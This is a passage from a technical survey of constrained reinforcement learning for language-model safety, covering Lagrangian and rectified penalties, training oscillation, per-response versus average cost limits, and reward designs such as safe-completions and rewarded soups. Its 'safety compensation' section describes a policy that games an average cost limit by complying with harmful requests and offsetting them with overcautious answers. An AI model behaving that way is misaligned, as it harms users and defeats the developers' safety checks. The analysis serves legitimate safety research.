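### When the constrained and weighted problems match

Let J(π) be a policy's average helpfulness minus any KL penalty, and J* the highest J within the limit. The constrained problem matches a weighted one if some finite λ* ≥ 0 satisfies

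J(π) − λ*(E[C] − b) ≤ J* for every policy π.

A policy that exceeds the limit by one point of average cost can therefore gain at most λ* points of J.

Such a weight λ* exists if some policy is strictly feasible, meaning its average cost is strictly below the limit, and there is no duality gap. When the model can represent every distribution over responses, strict feasibility guarantees that there is no gap, because J is concave and the average cost is linear in the response probabilities. With a KL penalty, the weighted problem at λ* has only one solution, which must also solve the constrained problem. Without a KL penalty, there may be ties, as with the equal mixture in the civility game.

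Strict feasibility fails when the limit equals the lowest achievable cost. In the civility game without a KL penalty, a finite multiplier exists even then, because the polygon has a corner at the top. With a KL penalty, no finite multiplier reaches the maximum ethical value of 2.4, which restates the earlier result that no finite ethical weight exists. But any required ethical value below 2.4 has a finite multiplier, so a developer who accepts slightly less than the maximum gets an exact solution again.

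A real network can't represent every distribution, so a gap may remain. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025) applies Lagrangian training to models that write database queries, and proves a bound on the gap similar to the one discussed earlier.

### A penalty that applies only above the limit

Pandit and colleagues replace the changing multiplier in their method, CS-RLHF, with a fixed coefficient on a *rectified* penalty:

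maximise E[H] − λ max(E[C] − b, 0).

The rectified penalty is zero for any policy within the limit and grows by λ for each point of cost above it. Unlike an ordinary weighted sum, it doesn't reward further reductions in cost once the policy has met the limit.

Their theorem assumes that helpfulness scores always lie between −Rmax and Rmax. It states that the optimal policy is at least as helpful as the best policy within the limit, and that its average cost exceeds the limit by at most ε if

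λ ≥ Rmax / ε.

The first part is correct. The best policy within the limit incurs no penalty, so the optimal policy's helpfulness minus its penalty must be at least as high as that policy's helpfulness.

The second part contains an error. The proof supposes that the optimal policy exceeds the limit by more than ε. Its total is then less than Rmax − λε, which is at most 0. The proof goes on to say that the best policy within the limit has a total of at least 0, which would be a contradiction. But scores between −Rmax and Rmax can be negative, so that policy's total may be as low as −Rmax. A contradiction requires Rmax − λε ≤ −Rmax, and the correct condition is

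λ ≥ 2Rmax / ε.

A simple case confirms that the factor of 2 is necessary. Let Rmax = 1, ε = 0.1 and b = 0, and suppose a model has two possible responses. The safe response has a helpfulness of −1 and a cost of 0, and the unsafe one has a helpfulness of 1 and a cost of 0.15. The published condition allows λ = 10. The unsafe response then scores 1 − 10 × 0.15 = −0.5, which is higher than the safe response's −1, and no mix of the two scores higher than the unsafe response alone. The optimal policy therefore exceeds the limit by 0.15, more than the guaranteed maximum of 0.1. With λ = 20, the unsafe response scores −2, so the safe response is optimal.

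The published condition is correct if all scores lie between 0 and Rmax. Adding a constant to every helpfulness score can't change which policy is best, so only the difference between the highest and lowest scores matters. Scores learned from comparisons usually include both positive and negative values, so they need the factor of 2. If the objective also includes a KL penalty, as it does in CS-RLHF's training, the numerator must also include β times the divergence from the reference model of some policy that meets the safety limit.

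The rectified penalty and an ordinary weighted sum both bound excess cost by 2Rmax/λ. For the weighted sum, the bound follows from comparing the optimal policy with one within the limit. Only the rectified penalty also guarantees that the optimal policy is at least as helpful as the best policy within the limit.

### Why the excess can be exactly zero

A finite coefficient is enough to eliminate the excess completely whenever the multiplier λ* exists, even though the condition λ ≥ 2Rmax/ε suggests that the coefficient would have to be infinite, as it does on the disc with no corners. This is a standard result about exact penalties in optimisation, although Pandit and colleagues don't derive it.

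Suppose that a policy exceeds the limit by e > 0. By the definition of λ*, its J is at most J* + λ*e. After the penalty, its total is at most

J* + λ*e − λe = J* − (λ − λ*)e.

If λ is greater than λ*, any policy that exceeds the limit has a penalised score below J*. The best policy within the limit incurs no penalty and scores J*, so only policies within the limit can be optimal. The penalised problem therefore has the same solutions as the constrained one for every λ above λ*.

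A threshold guarantee holds again, even with a KL penalty, because the penalty on cost has a kink at the safety limit. At that point, the penalty per unit of additional cost jumps from 0 to λ, and any λ larger than λ* is enough to stop the policy at the limit. The corner at the top of the civility game's polygon has a similar effect, although that corner comes from the environment rather than the objective.

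The next table uses the earlier game with β = 1, a uniform reference policy and a required ethical value of 1.2. These settings give a multiplier of about 0.73.

| Weight | Ethical value, weighted sum | Individual value, weighted sum | Ethical value, rectified penalty | Individual value, rectified penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 1.76 | 0.44 | 1.76 |
| 0.73 | 1.20 | 1.41 | 1.20 | 1.41 |
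| 1 | 1.61 | 1.14 | 1.20 | 1.41 |
| 2.62 | 2.38 | 0.61 | 1.20 | 1.41 |
| 100 | 2.40 | 0.59 | 1.20 | 1.41 |

When the weight is below the threshold, the weighted sum and the rectified penalty have the same optimum. Above it, maximizing the weighted sum continues to trade individual value for ethical value beyond the limit, while the optimum under the rectified penalty stays at the limit.

The developer doesn't know λ* but can bound it. If some policy π̄ has an average cost ξ below the limit, putting it into the definition of λ* gives

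λ* ≤ [J* − J(π̄)] / ξ ≤ [2Rmax + β KL(π̄ ‖ πref)] / ξ.

Suppose that helpfulness scores lie between −5 and 5, the limit on average cost is 0.5, and a model that always refuses has an average cost of 0.1. Ignoring the KL term, any coefficient above 10/0.4 = 25 removes the excess over the limit entirely. The corrected condition from the theorem would require a coefficient of 1,000 to keep the excess below 0.01. The first bound is smaller because it divides the range of helpfulness scores by the refusing model's slack under the limit (0.4), while the second divides it by the tolerance (0.01).

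Imperfect training and a duality gap both weaken the guarantee, but gradually. If training ends within η of the best penalised total, and the dual problem overstates J* by a gap Δ, the same argument gives

e ≤ (Δ + η) / (λ − λ*),

where λ* is now the multiplier that solves the dual problem. For the one-parameter model discussed earlier, which can't mix refusals and full answers freely, Δ is 0.67 and λ* is 1. A coefficient of 10 then limits the excess to about 0.07 points if training is otherwise exact. As with an ordinary ethical weight, a larger coefficient helps only if η doesn't grow along with it.

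The rectified penalty favors a larger η. An update includes the full penalty if the estimated average cost is above the limit, and leaves cost out otherwise. Near the optimum, these two kinds of update have to balance, so the penalty is active in only about λ*/λ of them. If λ* is 0.73 and λ is 30, about one update in 40 pushes hard towards safety, and the rest optimize only for helpfulness. A smaller λ makes training smoother but gives less protection.

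### How CS-RLHF performed

In one experiment, Pandit and colleagues separated the effect of the penalty from that of their new cost model. Human evaluators judged responses from four models trained with different combinations of the two.

| Cost model | Training objective | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjusted multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Rectified penalty | 70.3% | 63.0% |
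| CS-RLHF | Adjusted multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
| CS-RLHF | Rectified penalty | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The rectified penalty raised the share of safe responses by 6.3 percentage points with the old cost model and by 18.3 points with the new one. The gain may have been smaller with the old model because it classified most safe responses in these tests as unsafe. The average cost would then rarely fall below the limit, so the penalty would rarely switch off and would act almost like an ordinary weight. The prompts came from the team's own dataset, which resembles the data used to build the new cost model, so the improvement may be smaller on other prompts.

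In a larger test with 1,172 prompts, people also compared CS-RLHF with two versions of the method from *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*. Counting each tie as half a win, CS-RLHF won 60.0% and 57.4% of the comparisons on helpfulness, but 51.9% and 51.3% on harmlessness. Against the first version, it had 554 wins and 509 losses on harmlessness, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These results suggest that CS-RLHF is more helpful than the stepwise method and about as safe.

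The team's test of different coefficients fits the theory less well. With coefficients between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreak prompts stayed above a cost of 0.5, the boundary between safe and unsafe. With a coefficient of 30, every response fell below it, but many became much less helpful. In theory, raising the coefficient beyond λ* should leave helpfulness unchanged, because the penalty disappears once the *average* cost is within the limit. Either training was further from the optimum at 30, or the penalty in practice acted on individual responses or small batches. Pandit and colleagues say the penalty falls heavily on borderline responses, which fits the second explanation.

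### Oscillation during training

Adjusting the multiplier avoids having to choose a coefficient, but it can make training unstable. The multiplier rises while the average cost is above the limit, so it is at its highest when the cost reaches the limit. The cost then continues to fall, and the model becomes needlessly cautious. The multiplier then drops until the model is unsafe again.

Li and colleagues explain the mathematics with the simplest problem of this kind, in which x is adjusted to increase the product xy and y to decrease it. The solution is x = y = 0. Simultaneous gradient steps of size s each multiply the distance from the solution by √(1 + s²), so x and y spiral outwards however small s is. The average of their positions over all steps can still converge. For a language model, using the average policy would mean keeping every version from the training run and choosing one at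 random for each request, whereas developers normally deploy the last version.

The KL penalty counteracts the spiral. In the example with two responses, Li and colleagues set both step sizes to 0.6 and found that standard training failed to converge. The following rates are not in their paper but follow from its update rules close to the solution:

| Method | Change in distance from the solution per step |
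|---|---|
| Model and multiplier updated at the same time | grows by about 2% |
| Multiplier updated after the model, using the new policy | shrinks by about 1.5% |
| Optimistic method | shrinks by about 6% |

The result in the first row also depends on the step size. With simultaneous updates, the distance shrinks whenever the multiplier's step size is below β divided by the variance of the cost, here 0.05/0.21, or about 0.24. At a step size of 0.04, it shrinks by about 1.3% per step. So although the KL penalty rules out a finite ethical weight, here it makes ordinary Lagrangian training converge if the multiplier's step size is small enough.

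Li and colleagues propose the *optimistic* method in the last row. It first takes a trial step to predict how the model and multiplier will change, then takes the real step using the predicted values. They prove that the final policy and multiplier, not only their averages, converge to the solution at a steady rate. The proof requires bounded rewards, a strictly feasible policy and a model that can represent any distribution.

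For a real network, the proof guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of the best solution. The neighbourhood's size depends on the errors in each update and on the lowest probability that the policy gives to any response. With 10^450 possible responses, that probability is at most 10^-450, so the guarantee may give little information about a language model.

Their test on Alpaca-7B used a simpler version that applies the prediction only to the multiplier, replacing the current gradient g_t with 2g_t − g_(t−1). The optimistic version met the safety limit with competitive helpfulness, while standard training ended with worse safety. But Li and colleagues chose large steps to make standard training unstable. Their learning rate for the language model was about five times that of Dai and colleagues, and their step size for the multiplier was 12 to 50 times as large. The experiment is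 good evidence that prediction makes training more tolerant of large steps, but it does not show that Safe RLHF oscillated at its original settings.

### Computing the multiplier before training

Another way to avoid oscillation is to compute the multiplier first and keep it fixed. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* does this in two stages. The first stage is a calculation like MAP's, except that helpfulness is the objective and only cost has a limit. It finds the λ that minimises the dual function

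D(λ) = β E_x[ln E_y exp((H − λ(C − b)) / β)],

where the inner average is over the reference model's responses to prompt x. The second stage trains the language model once, with the weight fixed at the result.

The limit in this method is a required improvement over the reference model rather than an absolute cost, so the zero point of the scores can be arbitrary.

A test of the method on Alpaca-7B used eight required improvements, from −1.4 to 5.4 points, with multipliers computed from 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The predicted safety improvements agreed well with those of the trained models, which nearly met their limits. In *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning*, however, precomputed multipliers missed their targets on the same base model. A precomputed multiplier can't correct for a network that fails to reach the distribution the calculation assumed,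 whereas one adjusted during training responds to the model's actual cost.

Chittepu and colleagues use almost the same calculation and prove that the estimated multiplier approaches the correct one as the number of samples grows. But their error bound contains a factor that grows exponentially with 1/β. If both scores lie between −1 and 1, β is 0.1 and the search covers multipliers up to 2, the bound is useful only with more than 10^100 responses per prompt. The practical support for the method therefore comes from experiments, where three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters met the cost limit with the calculated multipliers.

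In the same experiments, Safe RLHF balanced helpfulness and harmlessness best of all the methods tested on 1,024 test prompts with Llama-3.2-3B, according to both learned scorers and GPT-4o-mini. Adjusting the multiplier during training can evidently work well despite its weaker convergence guarantees.

GPT-4o-mini's ratings barely differed between multipliers of 0, 0.6 and 2.0 when the language model being tested chose among sampled responses. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, whose ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned scorers. A judge that rates the two qualities almost alike can't detect a trade-off between them. But the same result would be expected if changing the multiplier mostly altered features that only the learned scorers respond to. Human ratings would be needed to distinguish between these explanations.

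## Safety on average and safety in every response

Lagrangian training limits a model's average cost, but a harmless answer to one user doesn't make up for a harmful answer to another. An average is enough to rule out violations in the ethical MDP, but it usually isn't when the cost is learned.

### Why an average suffices in the ethical MDP

Because the normative reward RN is never positive, good conduct elsewhere can't make up for a violation, and a VN of zero means that violations have probability zero. A VN close to zero still reflects how often violations occur. In the Public Civility Game, throwing the garbage at the other agent lowers the total normative reward by 10, so a policy with a VN of −0.1 does this in 1% of games.

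The guarantee also holds from every state. The threshold formula takes its maximum over all states, so above the threshold the optimal policy is ethical in each state, no matter how rarely the agent reaches it.

All this rules out violations only if some policy can avoid them.

### What a negative cost allows

The cost model in Safe RLHF assigns negative costs to safe responses, so they can offset harmful ones in the average. Suppose that 90% of a model's responses are safe, with a cost of −2 each, and 10% are harmful, with a cost of 10 each. The average cost is −1.8 + 1 = −0.8, which meets a limit of zero. If safe responses have a cost of −a and harmful ones have a cost of b, the limit allows a harmful share of up to a/(a + b), which is one in six in this example. If the safe responses had a cost of −10, the limit would allow one in two.

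Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem "safety compensation". Training for helpfulness can actively exploit it. Suppose that two prompts are equally common:

| Prompt | Response | Helpfulness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless question | Useful answer | 3 | −2 |
| Harmless question | Overcautious answer | 2 | −10 |
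| Harmful request | Refusal | 0 | −1 |
| Harmful request | Full compliance | 5 | 9 |

Without a KL penalty, the most helpful policy with an average cost of at most zero complies with every harmful request. It offsets the harm by giving the overcautious answer to seven out of eight harmless questions. The multiplier is only 0.125, because the overcautious answer lowers the cost by eight points and helpfulness by one. With a fixed weight, the best response to one prompt wouldn't depend on the other prompt. With a limit on the average it does, because a cost reduction that loses little helpfulness on one prompt keeps the multiplier low for both.

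Dai and colleagues limit the average cost only because reinforcement learning has difficulty enforcing a limit on every response. To control the probability of harm, they require the average cost to be at most −d, where d is a constant they choose.

This control is loose. If costs have a standard deviation of σ, the share of responses with positive costs can be as high as σ²/(σ² + d²), by Cantelli's inequality. With d = 3, as in their later rounds, and σ = 3, up to half of responses could have positive costs. The share would be about 16% if costs were normally distributed. To guarantee a share below 1% for any distribution, d must be about 10σ.

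### The prompts behind the average

The average cost also depends on the mix of prompts. In the first example, suppose the responses with a cost of 10 all come from jailbreak prompts, which make up 10% of the training prompts. If that share doubles to 20%, the average rises from −0.8 to 0.4 and the same model fails the limit. An attacker who sends only jailbreak prompts gets a harmful response every time.

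Dai and colleagues started with public safety datasets and chose a new mix of prompts for each round. Their later red-teaming made the prompts harder, but the average cost still describes only that mix. A type of attack that makes up one prompt in 10,000 adds only 0.001 to the average, even if every response to it has a cost of 10.

A large test has the same limitation. If 4,000 randomly chosen prompts produce no unsafe response, the true rate is below about 0.075% with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million prompts without a failure. Both figures assume that users send the same kinds of prompts as the testers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions in its alignment section that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

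### Costs that never fall below zero

Safe responses can't offset harmful ones if no cost is negative. The simplest choice is a cost of 1 for an unsafe response and 0 for a safe one. The average cost is then the probability of an unsafe response, so the model in the first example would fail any limit below 10%.

*Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends this to processes with many steps. To keep the chance of any unsafe step at most δ over T + 1 steps, it requires the average probability of being safe at a step to be at least 1 − δ/(T + 1). The expected number of unsafe steps is then at most δ, so the chance of one or more is also at most δ. For a conversation with 20 responses and a total risk of 1%, the average chance that a response is unsafe can be at most 0.05%.

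A count treats all violations as equally serious. Peng and colleagues keep the differences in severity by replacing C with max(C, 0). Their method, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), maximises

E[H] − λ E[max(C, 0)] − β KL(π ‖ πref).

CS-RLHF averages before it removes negative values, so its rectified penalty is zero for the model in the first example. RePO removes negative values before averaging, which gives a penalty of 1 × λ for the same model. Like RN, the penalty term in RePO's objective is never positive.

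Peng and colleagues prove that this problem is equivalent to a limit on every response if λ can grow without bound. With a KL penalty, no finite λ is enough to enforce that limit, just as no finite ethical weight is. In practice, λ rises with the average rectified cost of each batch, never falls, and stops at a preset maximum.

At each step, the algorithm uses the sign of each sampled response's cost to classify it as safe or unsafe. It trains on the safe responses for helpfulness alone, and on the unsafe ones for (helpfulness − λ × cost) / (1 + λ). This only approximates the objective, because the algorithm measures an unsafe response's cost relative to the expected cost for its prompt. Suppose a prompt's possible responses have costs of −2, 1 and 9, with probabilities of 10%, 45% and 45%. The expected cost is 4.3, so the penalty term makes the response with a cost of 1 *more* likely, but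 doesn't reward the safe response for its lower cost.

RePO still did well in experiments:

| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Instruction tuning only | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
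| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

With Safe RLHF, the Llama model had an average cost far below zero, yet almost a quarter of its responses had a positive cost. RePO also improved the helpfulness score slightly in both models, whereas Safe RLHF lowered it. Even with RePO, GPT-4 rated more than a quarter of the responses unsafe, but these were mostly responses to other prompts, so the last two columns are not directly comparable.

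The table doesn't show why RePO did better. The Llama model trained with RePO and the Alpaca model trained with Safe RLHF had nearly the same average cost and share of safe responses, so much of the gain may come from a lower average cost rather than a better distribution around it. Another experiment by Peng and colleagues isolates the effect better because it started from a model whose average cost already met the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with a limit on the average cost didn't make the model safer, but RePO reduced the number of unsafe responses.

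### High confidence about the average

A measured average can meet the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, address this with a method called HC-RLHF. They set some prompts aside and train on the rest with a deliberately strict limit, which applies to the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation. They then test the trained model on the prompts they set aside by computing

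average cost + t × (standard deviation / √m),

where m is the number of test responses and t comes from Student's t-distribution. For a limit of zero, the procedure returns the model only if this upper bound is at most zero. Otherwise it reports that it has found no solution. The probability of returning a model whose true average exceeds the limit is then at most δ, provided that the sample average is approximately normally distributed.

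This makes the claim about the average reliable, but it doesn't guarantee that each response is safe. In the first example, the standard deviation is 3.6. With 1,000 test prompts and δ = 0.1, the upper bound is typically about −0.65, so the model passes comfortably even though 10% of its responses are harmful.

The 90% confidence also applies to the whole procedure, which counts "no solution" as a success. If training always produced a model slightly over the limit, up to 10% of runs could pass the safety test by chance, and every model that passed would be unsafe.

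The cost model learns from comparisons alone, without Dai and colleagues' safety labels, so a cost of zero doesn't mark a boundary between safe and unsafe. The guarantee also depends on prompts after deployment resembling those in the test. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection and that harmful prompts may become more common.

They ran the procedure 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B with δ = 0.1 and a limit of zero. Every model passed the test, and none exceeded the limit on a larger set of held-out data. If the runs were independent, 30 successes would rule out failure rates above about 9.5% with 95% confidence, which is barely enough to confirm the promised maximum of 10%. On Llama3.2-3B, they tried five limits from 0 to −12, with one run each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF failed to meet −9 and −12.

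### Comparing whole distributions of costs

An average doesn't show how costs vary across responses. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares all of a model's costs with those of a reference model. When each model's costs are sorted from lowest to highest, *first-order stochastic dominance* requires the new model's cost to be no higher than the reference model's at every point in the ranking. Improving the best responses then can't make up for making the worst ones worse.

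Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), uses a weaker condition in training:

∫ max(Qref(q) − Qπ(q), 0) dq ≥ κ,

where Q(q) is the cost at quantile q, the point below which a fraction q of the costs lie. This adds up all improvements but ignores the quantiles where the new model is worse. Suppose that the reference model's responses all cost 0, while the new model's cost −12 in 90% of cases and 50 in the other 10%. The integral is 10.8. That satisfies the κ of 10 used in the experiments, even though the worst tenth of responses has become much more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee requires such deteriorations to vanish, and expect this to happen as training converges, but the constraint doesn't enforce it.

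RAD can also weight some quantiles more than others. One such weighting gives conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. The model in this example fails if only the worst tenth of outcomes counts.

Full dominance would still have limits. The reference model may be unsafe, and the comparison pools costs across all prompts. If the reference model's costs are −5 on one prompt and 5 on another, a new model that swaps them has the same cost distribution, even though its cost on the first prompt has risen from −5 to 5.

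The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B and seven ways of weighting the quantiles. According to the cost model, 55% of responses were safe before this training and 93% after Safe RLHF. Five of the seven RAD versions did better, with CVaR the highest at 97%. The version with equal weights reached only 92%, so the benefit seems to come from emphasising the worst responses. The CVaR model had a higher average cost than the Safe RLHF model, even though more of its responses were safe. It also scored lower on helpfulness.

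GPT-4o-mini compared the harmfulness of the models' responses to HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training. Against Safe RLHF, the version whose weights rise as a power of the quantile won 30.4% of comparisons and lost 20.7%, while the equal-weight version won 38.0% and lost 39.8%. This is encouraging evidence for focusing on the worst responses, though many of the differences were small compared with the variation between the three training runs.

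### Counting violations in each episode

Averages can hide the same problem in ethical agents. *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions* compares four training methods in Craftax, a survival game. In one task, killing a harmless creature counts as a violation. An agent trained only on the game score killed at least one harmless creature in 95% of episodes.

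One of the methods gives the agent a budget of k violations per episode and maximises the average of

σ(12(k + 0.5 − v)) × game score − v,

where v is the number of violations in the episode. The first factor is close to 1 while the agent is within its budget and close to 0 once it exceeds it, so a good score elsewhere can't compensate for a bad episode. After each step, the agent receives the resulting change in this quantity as its reward. It also observes its running totals, which show how much of the budget remains.

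On average game score against average violations, all four methods lie on roughly the same curve. They differ in how they spread the violations over episodes:

| Method | Game score | Episodes with more than one violation | Average violations in worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget of one per episode | 34.2 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Lagrangian, average limit of 0.5 | 34.3 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Fixed ethical weight of 0.1 | 35.3 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

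The fixed-weight agent also committed more violations on average, so the comparison with the Lagrangian agent is more informative. The difference between those two agents is real but small. It was much larger in a second task, where a violation was harvesting wood beyond a set amount. At similar game scores, the agent with a per-episode budget committed more than one violation in 10% of episodes, compared with 55% for the Lagrangian agent. But the agent with the per-episode budget used little of it, and one training run in the task collapsed.

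When the designers tolerated no violations, the choice of method mattered much less. With an ordinary penalty for each violation, only about 1% of episodes in the first task had any violations. As in the ethical MDP, violation counts can't be negative, so an average near zero means that few episodes can have violations.

### Gates and tiers

Developers can also build the priority on safety into the score of each response, instead of limiting a statistic over many responses. Meta did this for its Llama 2 chat models. The reward was the safety score alone if the prompt was tagged as risky or the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score alone otherwise (*Llama 2*, 2023).

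This gate resembles a lexicographic order because helpfulness counts only once a response is safe enough. On untagged prompts, all responses above the cut-off tie on safety, so meaningless safety differences between them have no effect. But the gate only switches between the two scores, so a response below the cut-off can still score higher than one above it. On an untagged prompt, a response with a safety score of 0.14 receives 0.14, while one with a safety score of 0.9 and a helpfulness score of 0.05 receives only 0.05.

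The gate also depends on the classifier. On Meta's test set, the cut-off caught 55% of unsafe responses. The other 45% would have received the helpfulness score unless their prompts were tagged.

*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a reward of −1 for an unsafe response, 1.25 for a safe one, and 2.5 for one that is both safe and friendly. Like the reward that made helpfulness conditional on a safe label, this ranks every safe response above every unsafe one, provided that the judge is right. The judge is the model being trained, which checks its own responses against ten categories of harm, so it may miss the same harms when judging a response as when writing it.

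Even perfect tiers don't give safety strict priority when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose one way of handling a task always earns 1.25, while another earns 2.5 if it is safe and −1 if it is unsafe, which happens with probability p. The risky way has the higher average whenever 2.5 − 3.5p > 1.25, so maximising average reward selects it if p is below about 36%. The "Safety First" axiom of Shakerinava and colleagues would rule out any such risk. The difference matters for agents that act over many steps, and for models that can't fully separate a friendly style from an unsafe one.

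### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI used a product in training GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give the reward for a response as

r = h × s,

where the helpfulness h and the safety s both lie between 0 and 1. A response that fully complies with the safety policy has s = 1, a severe violation has s = 0, and minor or borderline violations fall in between. A severe violation therefore earns nothing, however helpful it is.

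The product still lets helpfulness make up for a partial safety violation. A borderline response with h = 1 and s = 0.6 scores 0.6, more than a fully safe one with h = 0.5. Ranking responses by h × s is the same as ranking them by ln h + ln s, a weighted sum with equal weights on the logarithms.

The product of helpfulness and safety does give a guarantee for each prompt, although the paper doesn't state it. If some fully safe response has helpfulness h₀, another response can score higher only if its safety score is above h₀, because helpfulness is at most 1. Without a KL penalty, the best response to that prompt therefore has a safety score of at least h₀.

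At the other extreme, if every safe response scored zero for helpfulness, refusals and severe violations would both score zero overall. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by also counting indirect help, such as a well-explained refusal or a safe alternative.

They compared this approach with training a model either to comply or to refuse. In an experiment with otherwise matching models, human reviewers judged 90% of responses safe with the new approach and 87% with the old one. The reviewers found the new model's response more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old model's in 30%. In a similar test, 90% of GPT-5 Thinking's responses were judged safe, compared with 85% for the earlier model o3.

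The failures also became less severe. On prompts about biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The controlled experiment changed the example answers as well as the reward, so it doesn't isolate the effect of multiplying. The reward seems to encourage safe responses strongly, but it doesn't guarantee them, since reviewers still judged one response in ten unsafe.

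Documents from 2026 show that developers still score safety response by response. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at both safely completing unsafe requests and avoiding unnecessary refusals. This fits the aims of the 2025 method but doesn't establish that the reward is still calculated as a product. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training in which a judge considers how harmful the task is when labelling each response, so it can penalise needless refusals as well as harmful help. The safety tasks include jailbreaks, long conversations and tool use, and make up a fixed 5% of the training data for the model that teaches safety. Because this figure is a share of the data rather than a coefficient on a reward, it can't be compared with an ethical weight.

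## Averaging the parameters of models trained on different rewards

A developer who trains on weighted rewards, or under a cost limit, must choose the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness by the end of training, and changing it usually means another training run. With parameter interpolation, the developer instead trains one model for each reward and averages their parameters, and can then change the balance without further training.

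### How rewarded soups work

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, start every copy from the same instruction-tuned model and fine-tune each on a single reward. If θ_H is the list of parameters after training on helpfulness and θ_S the list after training on harmlessness, the combined model has the parameters

(1 − c)θ_H + cθ_S,

where the coefficient c lies between 0 and 1. The developer tries several values of c on validation prompts and keeps the best. With two rewards this takes two training runs, however many balances users want, whereas weighting the rewards takes one run per balance. The combined model also costs no more to run than either original.

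A network's output is a nonlinear function of its parameters, so the average of two good networks could easily be a bad one. The method relies on two assumptions, which Rame and colleagues call working hypotheses:

- *Linear mode connectivity:* on every reward, the averaged model scores at least as high as the same average of the original models' scores.
- *Pareto optimality:* the averaged models cover the whole Pareto front that this kind of fine-tuning can reach.

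Neither is a theorem about language models. Rame and colleagues acknowledge that linear mode connectivity lacks full theoretical guarantees, and in the same passage they cite a 2021 paper by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues for the view that alignment needs such guarantees. The citation is a rare link between the two literatures, but it doesn't extend the ethical-weight theorem to averaged parameters.

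Rewarded Soups proves a bound for rewards that are quadratic in the parameters, which is a fair approximation when fine-tuning changes the parameters only slightly. Suppose that each model scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other. With equal weights on the two rewards, the best averaged model scores 0.75. If the curvatures of the two rewards differ by at most a factor of 2 for every parameter, the bound limits any model's score to 0.78, so averaging loses at most 0.03. If they can differ by a factor of 10, the limit rises to 0.92, and averaging could lose up to 0.17.

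### The language-model experiments of 2023

Rame and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B to summarise Reuters news and Reddit posts, using PPO with a KL coefficient of 0.05. One reward model scored completeness and the other factual accuracy. They compared the averaged models with models trained on weighted sums of the two rewards. Their version of hypervolume measures the area between the solutions and an ideal point, so lower is better.

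| Task | Averaged parameters | Weighted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters news | 0.367 | 0.340 |
| Reddit posts | 1.176 | 1.186 |

With only two training runs, averaging was about 8% worse on the news and 1% better on the Reddit posts. On the other language tasks, averaging was compared with at most one jointly trained model, which weighted the rewards equally.

The experiments provide little evidence about harmlessness. One used prompts from the helpfulness and harmlessness data of Bai and colleagues, but all four of its reward models scored answers for adequacy. Rewards this similar favour averaging. In their image experiments, Rame and colleagues found that averaging performed better relative to joint training when the rewards were more alike, and they expect worse results when rewards are fully opposed. Bai and colleagues' reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness were close to fully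 opposed, since each did much worse than chance on the other's data.

### Mixing rewards multiplies the policies

Theory does give an exact way to combine models trained on different rewards, although it combines their probabilities rather than their parameters. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy for a single reward R_i is proportional to πref(y) exp(R_i(y)/β). Raise each of these policies to the power of its coefficient c_i and multiply them. If the coefficients sum to 1, the product is proportional to

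πref(y) exp[(c₁R₁(y) + c₂R₂(y)) / β],

which is the optimal policy for the mixed reward at the same β. The exact optimum is therefore a geometric mean of the single-reward policies, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, derive this rule and extend it to other penalties.

In the Public Civility Game, with β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, the geometric mean behaves quite differently from a random choice between the two models:

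| Policy | Unethical | Regimented | Ethical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the individual reward only | 90.3% | 8.2% | 1.5% |
| Trained on the ethical reward only | 0.0004% | 8.3% | 91.7% |
| Geometric mean with equal coefficients | 0.9% | 40.7% | 58.4% |
| Random choice between the two models | 45.1% | 8.3% | 46.6% |

The geometric mean makes a response rare if either model assigns it an extremely low probability, so the ethically trained model can almost rule out throwing garbage by itself.

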